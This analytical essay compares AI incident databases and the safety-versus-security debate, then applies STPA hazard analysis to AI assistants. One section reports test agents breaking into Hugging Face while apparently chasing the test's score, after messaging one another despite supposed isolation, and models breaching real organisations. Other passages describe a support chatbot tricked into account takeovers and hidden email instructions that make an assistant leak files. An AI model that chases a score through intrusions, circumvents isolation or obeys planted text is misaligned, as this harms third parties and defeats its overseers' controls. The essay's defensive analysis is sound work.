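In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 downstream developers, who build software on models that somebody else has trained. They grouped the worries these developers described into categories, then used the categories to code all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

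Gao and colleagues explicitly count vulnerabilities that malicious people exploit as AI failures, and their categories also cover malicious use of the software in general. Yet their definition of failure seems to exclude a lot of misuse, because it requires an AI component to behave in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way that results in immediate technical harm. Fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly doesn't obviously meet that definition.

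Gao and colleagues coded 874 incidents and found problems with reliability in 50.3 percent, harmful or biased output in 32.4 percent, irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9 percent, and malicious use in 27.7 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because one incident could get several codes. Across all their categories, they assigned 1,350 codes, or about 1.5 per incident.

The two misuse codes cover 270 and 242 incidents. If every malicious case also involved irresponsible use, the share of incidents with any misuse would be

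$$\frac{270}{874} \approx 31\%$$

and if no incident had both codes, it would be

$$\frac{270 + 242}{874} \approx 59\%$$

The true share lies somewhere between, and either end is well above the 22 percent in the child study.

Part of the difference comes from over-reliance, where people trust a system too much. Gao and colleagues count this as irresponsible use. Jiao and colleagues put it in their deployment group, together with designs that misleadingly make a chatbot seem human. These two problems account for 146 incidents. Reclassifying those incidents as misuse would by itself raise the misuse total in the child study from 297 to 443, or from 22 to 33 percent.

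There is a decent argument for each choice. Parasuraman and Riley earlier defined misuse as over-reliance, which supports Gao and colleagues' choice. But it seems odd to say that a lonely 14-year-old misused a companion chatbot that a company had designed to encourage attachment.

Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 practitioners on how important it is to address each concern. Irresponsible use came last, with an average of 4.21 out of 5. That is still a high score, but the ranking is strange given that irresponsible use appears in almost a third of incidents.

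### One hijacked chatbot under two schemes

In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support chatbot to help them take over Instagram accounts. Meta had authorized the chatbot to help people recover their accounts, and it accepted claims from people who did not own the accounts. The hijacked accounts included those of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the old Obama White House account.

Allmendinger and colleagues code this incident's risk type as a security vulnerability. They place security vulnerabilities in a broader group called "system failures", which covers systems that fail, make errors or come under attack. The takeover therefore goes into the same group as a chatbot that gets its facts wrong.

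Under MIT's causal scheme, the takeover would naturally be coded differently, as human, intentional and post-deployment, because the hackers acted, they expected the outcome, and the chatbot was already in use. A researcher using this scheme to count deliberate human acts would include the takeover, while someone who read "system failure" as "malfunction" would count it as a malfunction.

Both codes are accurate. The first describes what was wrong with the chatbot, and the second describes who took advantage of it. But the choice between them affects any attempt to measure misuse. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with companies' financial filings, 796 are coded as system failures. An unknown number of those 796 were attacks, so it would be wrong to say that 42 percent of the incidents were malfunctions.

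The databases also disagree about each party's role. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers of the chatbot, alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, since the hackers exploited a system that Meta offered to the public. Someone who used the AI Incident Database to study how responsibly companies deploy AI would therefore include some criminals in the sample.

A second scheme doesn't help much when an incident has several causes. In 2025 an AI system at a high school near Baltimore identified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure, but they also note that no person had to confirm the finding before the armed response. Under Gao and colleagues' rules, the incident would probably get two codes, reliability and irresponsible use, because they treat acting on a system's output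 without human oversight as a typical example of irresponsible use.

Either better recognition or a person looking at the picture would have spared the student. The share of incidents assigned to each primary cause is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a given fix would prevent. If the primary codes are roughly right, misuse played some part in more than 22 percent of the incidents in the child study, because that figure excludes incidents in which misuse was only a contributing cause.

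### What gets into the news

All of these counts depend on someone making an incident public, and the company responsible rarely does. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. The databases rely on media coverage, which is skewed towards large companies in the English-speaking world. Jiao and colleagues add that the media cover sudden, alarming events more than harms that build up slowly in private, such as dependence on a chatbot.

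This could distort the share of misuse in either direction. Fake images of a celebrity make the news, but the hurried nurse's mistake would probably be recorded as a medication error, and nobody outside the ward might learn that an AI assistant was involved. The counts also leave out malicious use by spies who are never caught and malfunctions that a colleague quietly corrects.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests that the databases give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. That may well be true of the number of incidents, but not of the shares due to misuse and malfunction. If both are undercounted by unknown amounts, the recorded ratio between them could be too high or too low.

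*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Google DeepMind, selected its cases even more narrowly. It examined about 200 reports from January 2023 to March 2024, all of them misuse, so it couldn't show how common misuse is compared with other failures. The newer studies at least code both. The 2024 study was useful evidence about how people misuse AI. Most of the people involved had used easily available features, for example to imitate someone's likeness, and needed little technical skill. That finding is now dated, given what Anthropic reported about GTG-1002.

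### Break-ins that no person wanted

The coding schemes so far share at least the assumption that a malicious incident involves a malicious person, but two disclosures in July 2026 don't fit it.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

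METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

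Hugging Face experienced an attack in which an intruder got into its systems without permission, and its staff had to find the intruder and shut it out much as they would a human one. For OpenAI, it was a safety failure, and an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because the agents did harm the company had not expected. Like the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, the agents seem to have pursued the score more than the purpose of the test.

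MIT's scheme can record an AI system as the cause, which is an advantage here, but its other two questions, about intent and timing, are hard to answer. The break-in was intentional if the agents expected to get into Hugging Face as a step towards their goal, but it was unintentional from OpenAI's side because OpenAI did not expect it. The timing is unclear because the agents were still being tested, while Hugging Face was operating as usual.

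The human contribution is clearer in Anthropic's cases, because somebody set up the tests incorrectly. The developer, which was also the user, was careless. A misuse category that covers only customers who break the rules would exclude this carelessness.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database in which every relevant record must state the mechanism by which an agent failed. The general databases leave this to optional schemes or the written description. The requirement would help OpenAI and Anthropic avoid repeating their mistakes. An organisation in Hugging Face's position would also want to know how the intruder got in, whether or not the intruder was a person.

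## Should safety engineering cover deliberate misuse?

The July 2026 break-in was a security problem for Hugging Face and a safety problem for OpenAI, so it is hard to say who was responsible for preventing it. Responsibility is also hard to assign when the attacker is human. Safety engineers have long dealt with careless people, and a hospital could reasonably ask one to stop nurses from pasting in the wrong chart. It is less obvious that the same engineer should also deal with a stranger who plants text in a patient's record, or a staff member who wants to hurt the patient.

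Some people would leave misuse and exploitation to security specialists and the police, because preventing accidents and resisting attackers take different skills. Others think an assistant that becomes dangerous as soon as someone hostile interacts with it was never safe. Those in between treat safety and security as separate goals but ask anyone who manages an AI system's risks to pursue both. Much of the disagreement comes from a mathematical difference between accidents and attacks.

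### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $\theta$ stand for the choices a designer makes about a system, $x$ for the conditions the system meets (a question, a chart, a tired nurse), and $L(\theta, x)$ for the loss, meaning the amount of harm that results. Someone who wants to prevent accidents looks for the design with the lowest expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

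Here $D$ is the distribution of conditions, or how often each one occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. A rare condition adds little to the average unless it causes a great deal of harm.

An attacker doesn't wait for conditions to occur. Someone who wants to resist attacks therefore solves a different problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

$A$ is the set of things the attacker can do. For each design, the engineer looks for the attack that would do the most harm, then picks the design for which that harm is smallest. How often the same conditions would arise by chance doesn't matter. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues describe safety work as mostly reducing the average loss and security work as reducing the worst loss.

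Suppose the company that sells the hospital its assistant handles ten million queries a day from all its customers. One odd combination of entries in a chart makes the assistant suggest ten times the right dose, and this combination turns up once in a million queries. The number of wrong doses per day is about

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

If the company redesigns its forms so that the combination becomes ten times rarer, wrong doses will fall to about one a day. But someone who knows the combination and can write it into a record will still cause a wrong dose on every attempt.

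Attacks are hard to count as one more condition in $D$ because their frequency is hard to predict. If people make $n$ successful attempts a day, the original design produces $10 + n$ wrong doses. The company can estimate the 10 from its logs, but past attacks are a poor guide to $n$, which may be zero for years and then jump into the thousands after somebody posts the trick online. Patients' allergies don't change in response to the software's design, but $n$ does, because an easy attack attracts more people and blocking one route leads attackers to look for another.

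The worst-case method is also difficult to apply, because engineers must decide what belongs in $A$. If the attacker can do anything, including replacing the assistant with his own software, the worst loss is the same for every design and the formula can't help engineers choose one. They need a threat model to rule out some actions, and deciding which ones takes as much judgement as estimating $D$.

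The two methods can also lead to different designs. Suppose the company can block the attack completely, but the fix makes the assistant worse at reading unusual charts, and ordinary errors rise from 10 a day to 30. The fix helps if it stops more than 20 successful attacks a day, but it does harm if nobody is attacking. An engineer who looks only at average errors in the logs would reject the fix, while one who thinks only about the attack would accept it.

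This kind of conflict has occurred in real systems. Qi and colleagues point to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to attack but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The studies they cite date from 2017 to 2022, so we can't tell from them how large the trade-off is for current language models.

### The case for keeping the fields apart

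Few researchers argue outright that safety engineers should ignore attackers. The position appears mostly in how organisations divide work and in definitions such as that of Lin and colleagues, who reserve "safety" for unintended harm. The best argument for it is that methods for handling accidental faults don't transfer to deliberate attacks. An engineer who ranks faults by how often they occur will put a one-in-a-million fault near the bottom of the list, but an attacker may choose to trigger that fault.

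The obvious reply is that engineers can learn a second method, suited to adversaries, and that AI developers need it anyway. Qi and colleagues describe how companies collect examples of prohibited requests and train their models to refuse them. This method reduces the average loss over a fixed set of examples, which suits accidents, but safety teams were already using it against adversaries, who can try other wordings.

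A supporter of separation could answer that this is what goes wrong when safety people do security work. That seems a better reason to bring in security specialists than to take responsibility for refusals away from the safety team, because the same refusals protect people who ask for something dangerous without meaning harm.

Separating safety from security also makes sense if few people can think like an attacker. Safety work often requires understanding how a product affects the people around it, while security work requires practice in building defences against opponents who adapt. One team of security specialists serving many products might do more good than the same people spread thinly across all of them. But such a team can help only if somebody calls it in, and an analysis that considers only accidents has no step that would prompt anyone to do so.

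Others worry that "safety" will come to cover so much that it means very little. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word's meaning has already widened a lot. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of ideas related to harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It now also covers adults, single incidents and unintentional acts.

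Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, they say, "safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on people's mood. They think this has encouraged more thorough risk assessments and made people specify which harms they mean, but has also contributed to quarrels between factions. They don't take a position on whether the expansion is good overall.

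Someone who favours separation could reasonably add that a safety certificate covering accidents, injustice, extinction and crime would be very hard to check. But attackers don't fit the pattern well, because Fearnley and Habli are concerned with which harms count and how severe they must be, and an attacker is another cause of harms that already count. An overdose damages a patient's health, which is central to even the oldest definitions of safety, and the definition Fearnley and Habli start from doesn't mention intent.

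Asking engineers to answer for a crime does not make the criminal less to blame. Many people feel that the blame belongs to him, and involving engineers may seem to excuse him. But a court can convict the staff member who tricks an assistant into justifying a dose he knows is wrong, and the hospital can still ask how one employee could do this without anyone noticing.

The history of machinery gives some support to that reply. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, recall that factory owners and machine designers used to blame injuries on workers who misused the machines. Designers eventually adopted the principle that if a worker's safety depended on some action, the machine should not let him continue until he had taken it.

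This worked partly because workers did not want to lose their fingers. An attacker wants the guard off and will spend time removing it. So the factories' experience is a very good reason to stop blaming careless users, but it gives less reason to expect that design can deal with hostile ones.

### The case for covering attackers

A patient who gets ten times the right dose is in the same danger whether the cause was a misplaced decimal point or text planted by an attacker. If a company says its assistant is safe, the patient will assume this covers both.

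Engineering practice gives this point some support. In industries such as transport and energy, companies often have to write a safety case, which Fearnley and Habli describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a particular context. At the hospital, the context includes outside clinics whose letters go into patients' records. A safety case that assumes all those letters are honest does not describe the hospital's real context.

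One objection to covering deliberate misuse is that almost anything is dangerous in the wrong hands. A kitchen knife can kill, yet nobody thinks knife makers have failed at safety engineering. But safety has never meant zero risk. People accept the risk of knives because knives are useful, one knife can hurt only a few people, and there is no good way to make a knife that cuts food but can't hurt people. These judgements already take deliberate harm into account.

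Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives a harder example, in which people with malicious intent can use an accurate facial recognition system to single out members of a group. The more accurate the system, the better it works for them, yet an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would record each gain in accuracy as an improvement. Following Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the organisation around it, and that a system can be dangerous even when a component is perfectly reliable.

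If safety depends on who uses a model and where, nobody can declare a general-purpose model safe on its own. Not all supporters of this view accept that consequence, but Dobbe does, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He suggests that simpler systems built for the purpose would make more sense for many safety-critical jobs. That advice may still be right even though a developer that sells one model to everybody will find it hard to follow.

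Another argument for covering misuse is that a protection doesn't protect anyone if any hostile user can remove it. Qi and colleagues make a version of this argument, citing Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016). They say that when a failure would be catastrophic, security has to be strong enough to limit the harm even in the worst case.

The argument goes too far as a general rule, because most users aren't hostile. A refusal that a determined person can get around may still stop a distressed or curious one. Qi and colleagues make this point themselves, citing a 2019 study of image recognition by Hendrycks and Dietterich. In that study, a defence that had failed as security, because attackers had already beaten it, still improved safety by making the models considerably better at handling ordinary damage to images.

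How much the removable protection matters therefore depends on the harm. If a chatbot's filter stops 99 percent of insults, the rest are annoying but tolerable. The same success rate is more worrying when people are seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because those who get through may be the ones who tried hardest, and even one of them could cause those deaths.

### What the car crashes support

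Some of the writing that people cite for a wider idea of safety is about carelessness and bad management, and has little to do with attackers. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* looks at two fatal car crashes. In one, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. The car's software hadn't identified the woman correctly, but Uber's managers also rarely used the system they had for reviewing operators' behaviour. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

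In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but didn't react. Investigators found that he had relied too much on Autopilot and hadn't understood its limits, and that the car didn't monitor his attention well.

In both cases the safety feature existed and somebody failed to use it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that studying only departures from the designer's intentions leaves out much of what goes wrong. Kroll and colleagues add that prosecutors charged the Uber operator with negligent homicide. Their paper uses the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little real control.

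These are strong reasons for safety engineers to cover careless misuse, but much weaker reasons for them to cover attacks. Kroll and colleagues say that an analyst should generally assume a system's operators are acting in good faith and doing their best with the information they have. That assumption is sensible for investigating the Uber crash but very badly suited to investigating the planted text.

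Part of the argument does carry over. Dobbe notes that a system can be safe even when one of its parts is unreliable, and gives aviation weather forecasts as an example. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots get real-time measurements and are trained to handle sudden changes, so a bad forecast seldom causes a crash.

Similarly, the hospital could set the drug pump to reject any dose above a fixed limit. This would stop a tenfold overdose whether a decimal error, a pasted chart or a stranger's text had caused it, and no one would need to know which. The limit would prevent a lot of harm, but the hospital would still need someone to think about attackers, because an attacker who learned of the limit could aim for a harmful dose just below it.

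### Two goals, both required

Qi and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the fields separate. They argue that an organisation should explicitly pursue both safety and security, whatever terms it prefers.

A security failure often leads to a safety failure, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes. Preventing the harm may therefore depend on security work that a safety team doesn't normally do.

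Separating the goals also makes it easier to judge a measure fairly. Watermarks, for example, are hidden signals that developers put into AI-generated text or images, and they can help ordinary people recognise what a machine made. They are much less useful against a forger, who can reword a text to remove the mark while keeping its meaning. Qi and colleagues worry that lawmakers will write rules suited to honest use and then expect them to solve deliberate misuse as well.

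They also found signs that security gets lost when people put everything under "safety". A search of a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models returned 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none about the security of AI. A word count is crude evidence, and Meta may have discussed attacks in other terms. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if broadening "safety" doesn't by itself bring in the people who know about attacks.

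In 2024 Qi and colleagues argued that a model's refusal is a part of the system worth defending for its own sake, as practice for more capable models. They were replying to critics who said that jailbreaks hardly matter because jailbroken models tend to give naive and impractical answers to questions such as how to build a bomb. The reply was a good one, and the GTG-1002 break-ins of 2025 have strengthened it.

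This position is weakest on cases that fall between accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some people give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, citing Microsoft's Tay as an example. If a company has one team for accidents and another for attackers, each may assume that the other handles these users. Requiring both goals solves this only if someone also has the job of looking for such cases.

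### What institutions have done

Medical device regulation in the United States shows the risk of leaving security unstated. According to Qi and colleagues, manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under federal quality rules, but their risk assessments left out security. In Qi and colleagues' account, the Food and Drug Administration therefore had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress had to pass legislation in 2022 requiring them to.

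Part of the delay may have occurred because older devices often had no network connection, so a remote attacker had few ways to reach them. But a general duty to manage risk evidently didn't lead manufacturers to consider attackers without being prompted. This counts against keeping safety and security entirely separate, because the safety process had a gap. It also counts against relying on a broad definition of safety to cover security, because a rule about "risk" could easily have included attacks but in practice didn't.

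The National Science Foundation, which funds research in the US, excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" from its programme on safe systems that learn from data. The programme did cover reliability under human error, so it could have funded a project on the hurried nurse but not one on the planted text. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on defending AI against deception through a separate programme. But a researcher who wanted to study how well a single safeguard works against both nurses' errors and deliberate attacks would have had to persuade one of the two funders that half the project was relevant.

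Keeping safety separate from security has had an advantage in nuclear policy. American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because explaining how to guard a site can reveal how to attack it. If they had treated the two as one subject, they might have shared less about preventing accidents.

The distinction was also hard to translate, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues warn that negotiations over "AI safety" could run into the same problem. The nuclear field had good reasons to separate safety from security, but it has found that the separation can go too far. Qi and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the two nuclear communities would benefit from working together more closely.

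The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fearnley and Habli quote the institute's earlier view that safety included "future societal harms", among them biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. Announcing the change, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

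The UK government already counted misuse as a safety risk before the renaming. The discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit listed misuse as one of three categories of risk, alongside societal harms and loss of control. The renaming gave misuse more prominence and dropped a group of social harms that mostly involve no attacker. "Security" here also has much to do with national security and crime, so it means more than protecting a computer system.

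### Words, or who does the work

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the label "safety" usually matters, because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, what gets funded and which experts governments consult. The label hardly matters if people agree about which harms to prevent and who should prevent them.

One proposed definition counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Defending a model against attackers clearly meets this definition. But its proponents reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because this would leave out useful philosophical, social and policy work that doesn't use engineering methods.

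This helps with the disagreement over attackers. Someone can say that preventing malicious use is part of the field of AI safety without saying that engineers trained in accident prevention should do it. Lin and colleagues and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would use different words, but they could agree about whom the hospital should hire.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that a field with the broadest definition will also reduce harm most effectively, because it can judge every project on its merits instead of ruling some out in advance. This is persuasive if decision-makers can judge unfamiliar projects well, but committees often favour what they understand. A security specialist on a panel of accident researchers could do worse than one with a small budget of her own, so there is a case for protecting specialist programmes even within a broad field.

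One way to test whether a dispute is about words is to imagine changing only the name. In the case of the National Science Foundation's programme, the exclusion mattered, not the name. Renaming the programme would have left the same researchers ineligible, while removing the exclusion would have allowed some of them to apply.

The same test suggests that anyone who claims a system is safe should have to consider deliberate misuse, since the claim is otherwise incomplete in a way that patients and customers can't see. But the work can be shared. The hospital's safety engineer could list what the assistant must never cause, and a security specialist could then try to make it happen.

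### What each position would leave undone

Strictly separating safety from security would leave no team responsible for the malicious staff member, whose case isn't an accident and also falls outside Lin and colleagues' formal definition of security. It would also make useful information easy to lose. The security team needs the safety team's list of very rare faults, but neither team would have a particular reason to ask the other about it.

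Fully including deliberate misuse would put the staff member and the planted text on the safety engineer's list, but wouldn't give her the skills to deal with them. She might look for attacks in past records, find none, and estimate a very low chance of one. Her analysis would look more complete than one that openly left attackers out, but could be worse, because managers might stop looking for a specialist.

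Requiring both goals deals with most of this, but it doesn't settle which design of the assistant to choose. One makes 10 ordinary errors a day and leaves a route open to attackers, while the other makes 30 errors and has no such route. Qi and colleagues say that people should understand such tensions and balance the two goals, but they offer no rule for doing so. The company would have to guess whether there will be more than 20 successful attacks a day, and choosing the second design would mean accepting more harm to patients now to prevent attacks that may never come.

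## How can one hazard analysis cover both accidents and attacks?

Some safeguards protect against both accidents and attacks. The limit on the hospital's drug pump would stop a tenfold overdose whatever caused it. Engineers can look for such safeguards through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before any harm occurs.

Many traditional methods start from a list of parts and the ways each could break. Nancy Leveson's method starts from the harm and works back to anything that could cause it, including an attacker. It works fairly well for AI systems that act through tools such as email, but it takes a lot of skilled work and doesn't estimate how likely anything is.

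### Harm without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill even though no component of the cars or ferries had failed. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device therefore disabled rental cars parked on moving ferries, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks to remove them.

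In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a common traditional method, an engineer goes through a system's parts one at a time and asks how each could fail and what would follow. For the anti-theft device, she might list failing to stop a thief and disabling a car at random. She would probably miss the problem that occurs when the device works perfectly on a ferry, because that problem comes from the combination of the device and the boat.

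AI developers can make the same mistake with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kroll and colleagues point out that a benchmark score describes only one component, the model, and that good scores are necessary but do not show that the whole system is safe. The hospital's assistant could answer every question about doses correctly and still suggest a dangerous dose if a nurse pastes in the wrong chart.

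### Safety as a control problem

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, its current picture of the process. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause a disaster even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft landing. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors reported a touchdown. The software therefore treated the craft as landed and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. Leveson and Thomas identify the craft as the Mars Polar Lander and say it was 40 meters above the surface when the engines shut down. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

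A false picture of a system's state does the same damage whether it arises by accident or somebody creates it on purpose. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program spin too fast while the control system showed normal readings. A mechanical speed limit could have prevented the damage, and would also have protected the centrifuges if a speed sensor had broken.

The method that Leveson built on this idea is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

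1. Name the losses that people want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in a particular context.
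4. Find scenarios that explain why a controller might take those actions, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, a security extension of STPA. The control structure and the unsafe actions stay the same. The main change is in the fourth step, where the analyst asks how a signal could be wrong or late by accident and also how someone could forge, alter or block it.

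This reverses the usual order of security work, which often begins with a threat model. Young and Leveson shift attention from the threat to the structure that lets the system enter a vulnerable state. A company can usually list its unacceptable losses more easily than all its possible attackers. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, a 2020 paper, adds that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats.

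### An assistant that can send files

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, finds files and sends them to clients. If the assistant can't tell who should receive a file, it shows the employee a draft and waits for her approval. Otherwise it sends the file at once.

The firm first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Strangers could receive clients' private information, or clients could miss tax deadlines because their papers arrived late. The second loss belongs on the list because if the firm considered only privacy, the safest assistant would be one that never sent anything.

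The hazard behind the first loss is that a confidential file leaves the firm and goes to someone with no right to it. This description leaves out the assistant, the employee and any attacker. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to omit causes at this stage, because naming one makes it easier to overlook the others. Reversing the hazard gives a first constraint, that confidential files may go only to people with a right to them.

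The firm next draws the control structure. The firm's partners decide who may see each file. The employee gives the assistant requests and approves its drafts, and the assistant sends commands to the mail system. The mail system reports what it has sent to the assistant, and the assistant shows its drafts to the employee. The firm might notice while drawing this that the partners get no report of what the assistant sends.

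Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the command to send or share a file, they might look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking it causes a hazard | The assistant doesn't send a client her tax return before the deadline |
| Taking it causes a hazard | The assistant sends a confidential file outside the firm to someone with no right to it |
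| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant sends accounts before a partner has removed another client's figures |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant shares a file through a link and leaves the link open after the work is finished |

An unsafe control action must specify the context that makes it unsafe. Here the context is that the assistant sends a confidential file outside the organisation to a recipient who has no right to it. Without the detail about the recipient, the description would also cover transfers that accountants make routinely and that the firm built the assistant to handle.

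The firm then looks for reasons this could happen. A client might write "please send the accounts to Alex", meaning Alex at her bank. The assistant matches the name to an Alex at one of her suppliers, detects no ambiguity, and sends the accounts without asking her.

On another day, the assistant does ask the employee to approve a draft, which is addressed to the supplier. She has already approved forty correct drafts since breakfast, and she approves this one without reading the address.

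The assistant could also follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in an email, as happened in the prompt injection attack on Copilot. When the employee asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, treats it as a request from her, and sends the outsider the accounts.

The firm could respond by improving how the assistant matches names, telling staff to read drafts, and installing a detector for hidden instructions. Each of these would help with one scenario and would sometimes fail. But all three scenarios end in the same command to the mail system, so the firm could put one constraint there:

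> The mail system must not release a confidential file, or anything derived from it, to an address that a partner has not already approved for that file.

The check has to run outside the language model, and neither the assistant nor the employee's approval button must be able to change the list of addresses. The partners keep the list in a separate program. The mail system then blocks the message to the wrong Alex even if the employee approved it, and the message to the outsider even if his hidden text fooled the assistant. The words "anything derived from it" are needed because the assistant could otherwise copy the figures into the body of an email.

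The constraint does not prevent every leak. A partner may approve the wrong address, or an attacker may take over an approved client's mailbox. An approved service could also relay the file to an outsider, as in EchoLeak. The constraint also makes missed deadlines more likely, because a client who needs her accounts sent to a new lender by five o'clock must wait for a partner to approve the address.

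### Why the cause still matters

Because one constraint blocks all three messages, the firm might stop asking what caused them. It would then have trouble deciding how much to spend on the problem, what to watch for, and what to do after the constraint blocks a message.

The firm can check a sample of the assistant's drafts and sent mail to estimate how often the assistant misreads a message. It can measure careless approval by slipping in a few test drafts with obviously wrong addresses and counting how many are approved. But it has no similar way to estimate how many planted instructions will arrive, because past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

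The warning signs differ as well. Misreadings should appear as scattered blocks, often involving similar names. An employee who approves everything may cause no blocks for weeks, so the firm has to look at how quickly she approves drafts and how often she rejects one. A planted instruction may cause only one block, which someone should trace to the email the assistant had just read.

After a misreading, the firm should correct the address match and perhaps apologise to the client for the delay. If the employee approves everything, the firm should probably show her fewer drafts, because another reminder to be careful won't keep her attentive through forty of them. After an attack, it should isolate the email, search other mailboxes for copies, and check what else the assistant did after reading it. If the firm mistook the attack for a misreading, it might correct an address and leave the hostile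 email in the mailbox, where the assistant could read it again.

### Separate analyses, joined later

Other organisations run one analysis for accidents and another for attacks, then compare the results. They often use a fault tree for the first and an attack tree for the second. An engineer starts a fault tree with an unwanted event and works down to the faults that could cause it, noting whether one fault is enough or several must occur together. An attack tree has the same structure, but it starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the steps that could achieve it. Analysts may mark each step with its cost or the skill it requires.

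Fault trees can produce the probabilities that STPA lacks. In the firm's fault tree, a leak through the approval window requires both a wrong draft and an employee who misses the mistake:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{wrong draft}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong draft})$$

Suppose one draft in 1,000 has the wrong address, and employees in a trial missed one wrong address in 100. The chance that a draft causes a leak is then one in 100,000. At 5,000 drafts a week, the firm would expect a leak about every 20 weeks.

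But people in a trial know that someone is watching. If employees approve everything on an ordinary busy day, the second probability is 1 and the firm should expect five leaks a week. An attacker can make the estimate even worse, because a planted instruction can both produce the wrong draft and make it look routine. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities in this way and then ignore the risk.

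Some analysts put faults and attacks in the same tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) lists these attack-fault trees and STPA-Sec as ways to study safety and security together. It also describes a method that combines STPA with a NIST framework for threats and vulnerabilities. The method automatically checks for conflicts between safety and security measures.

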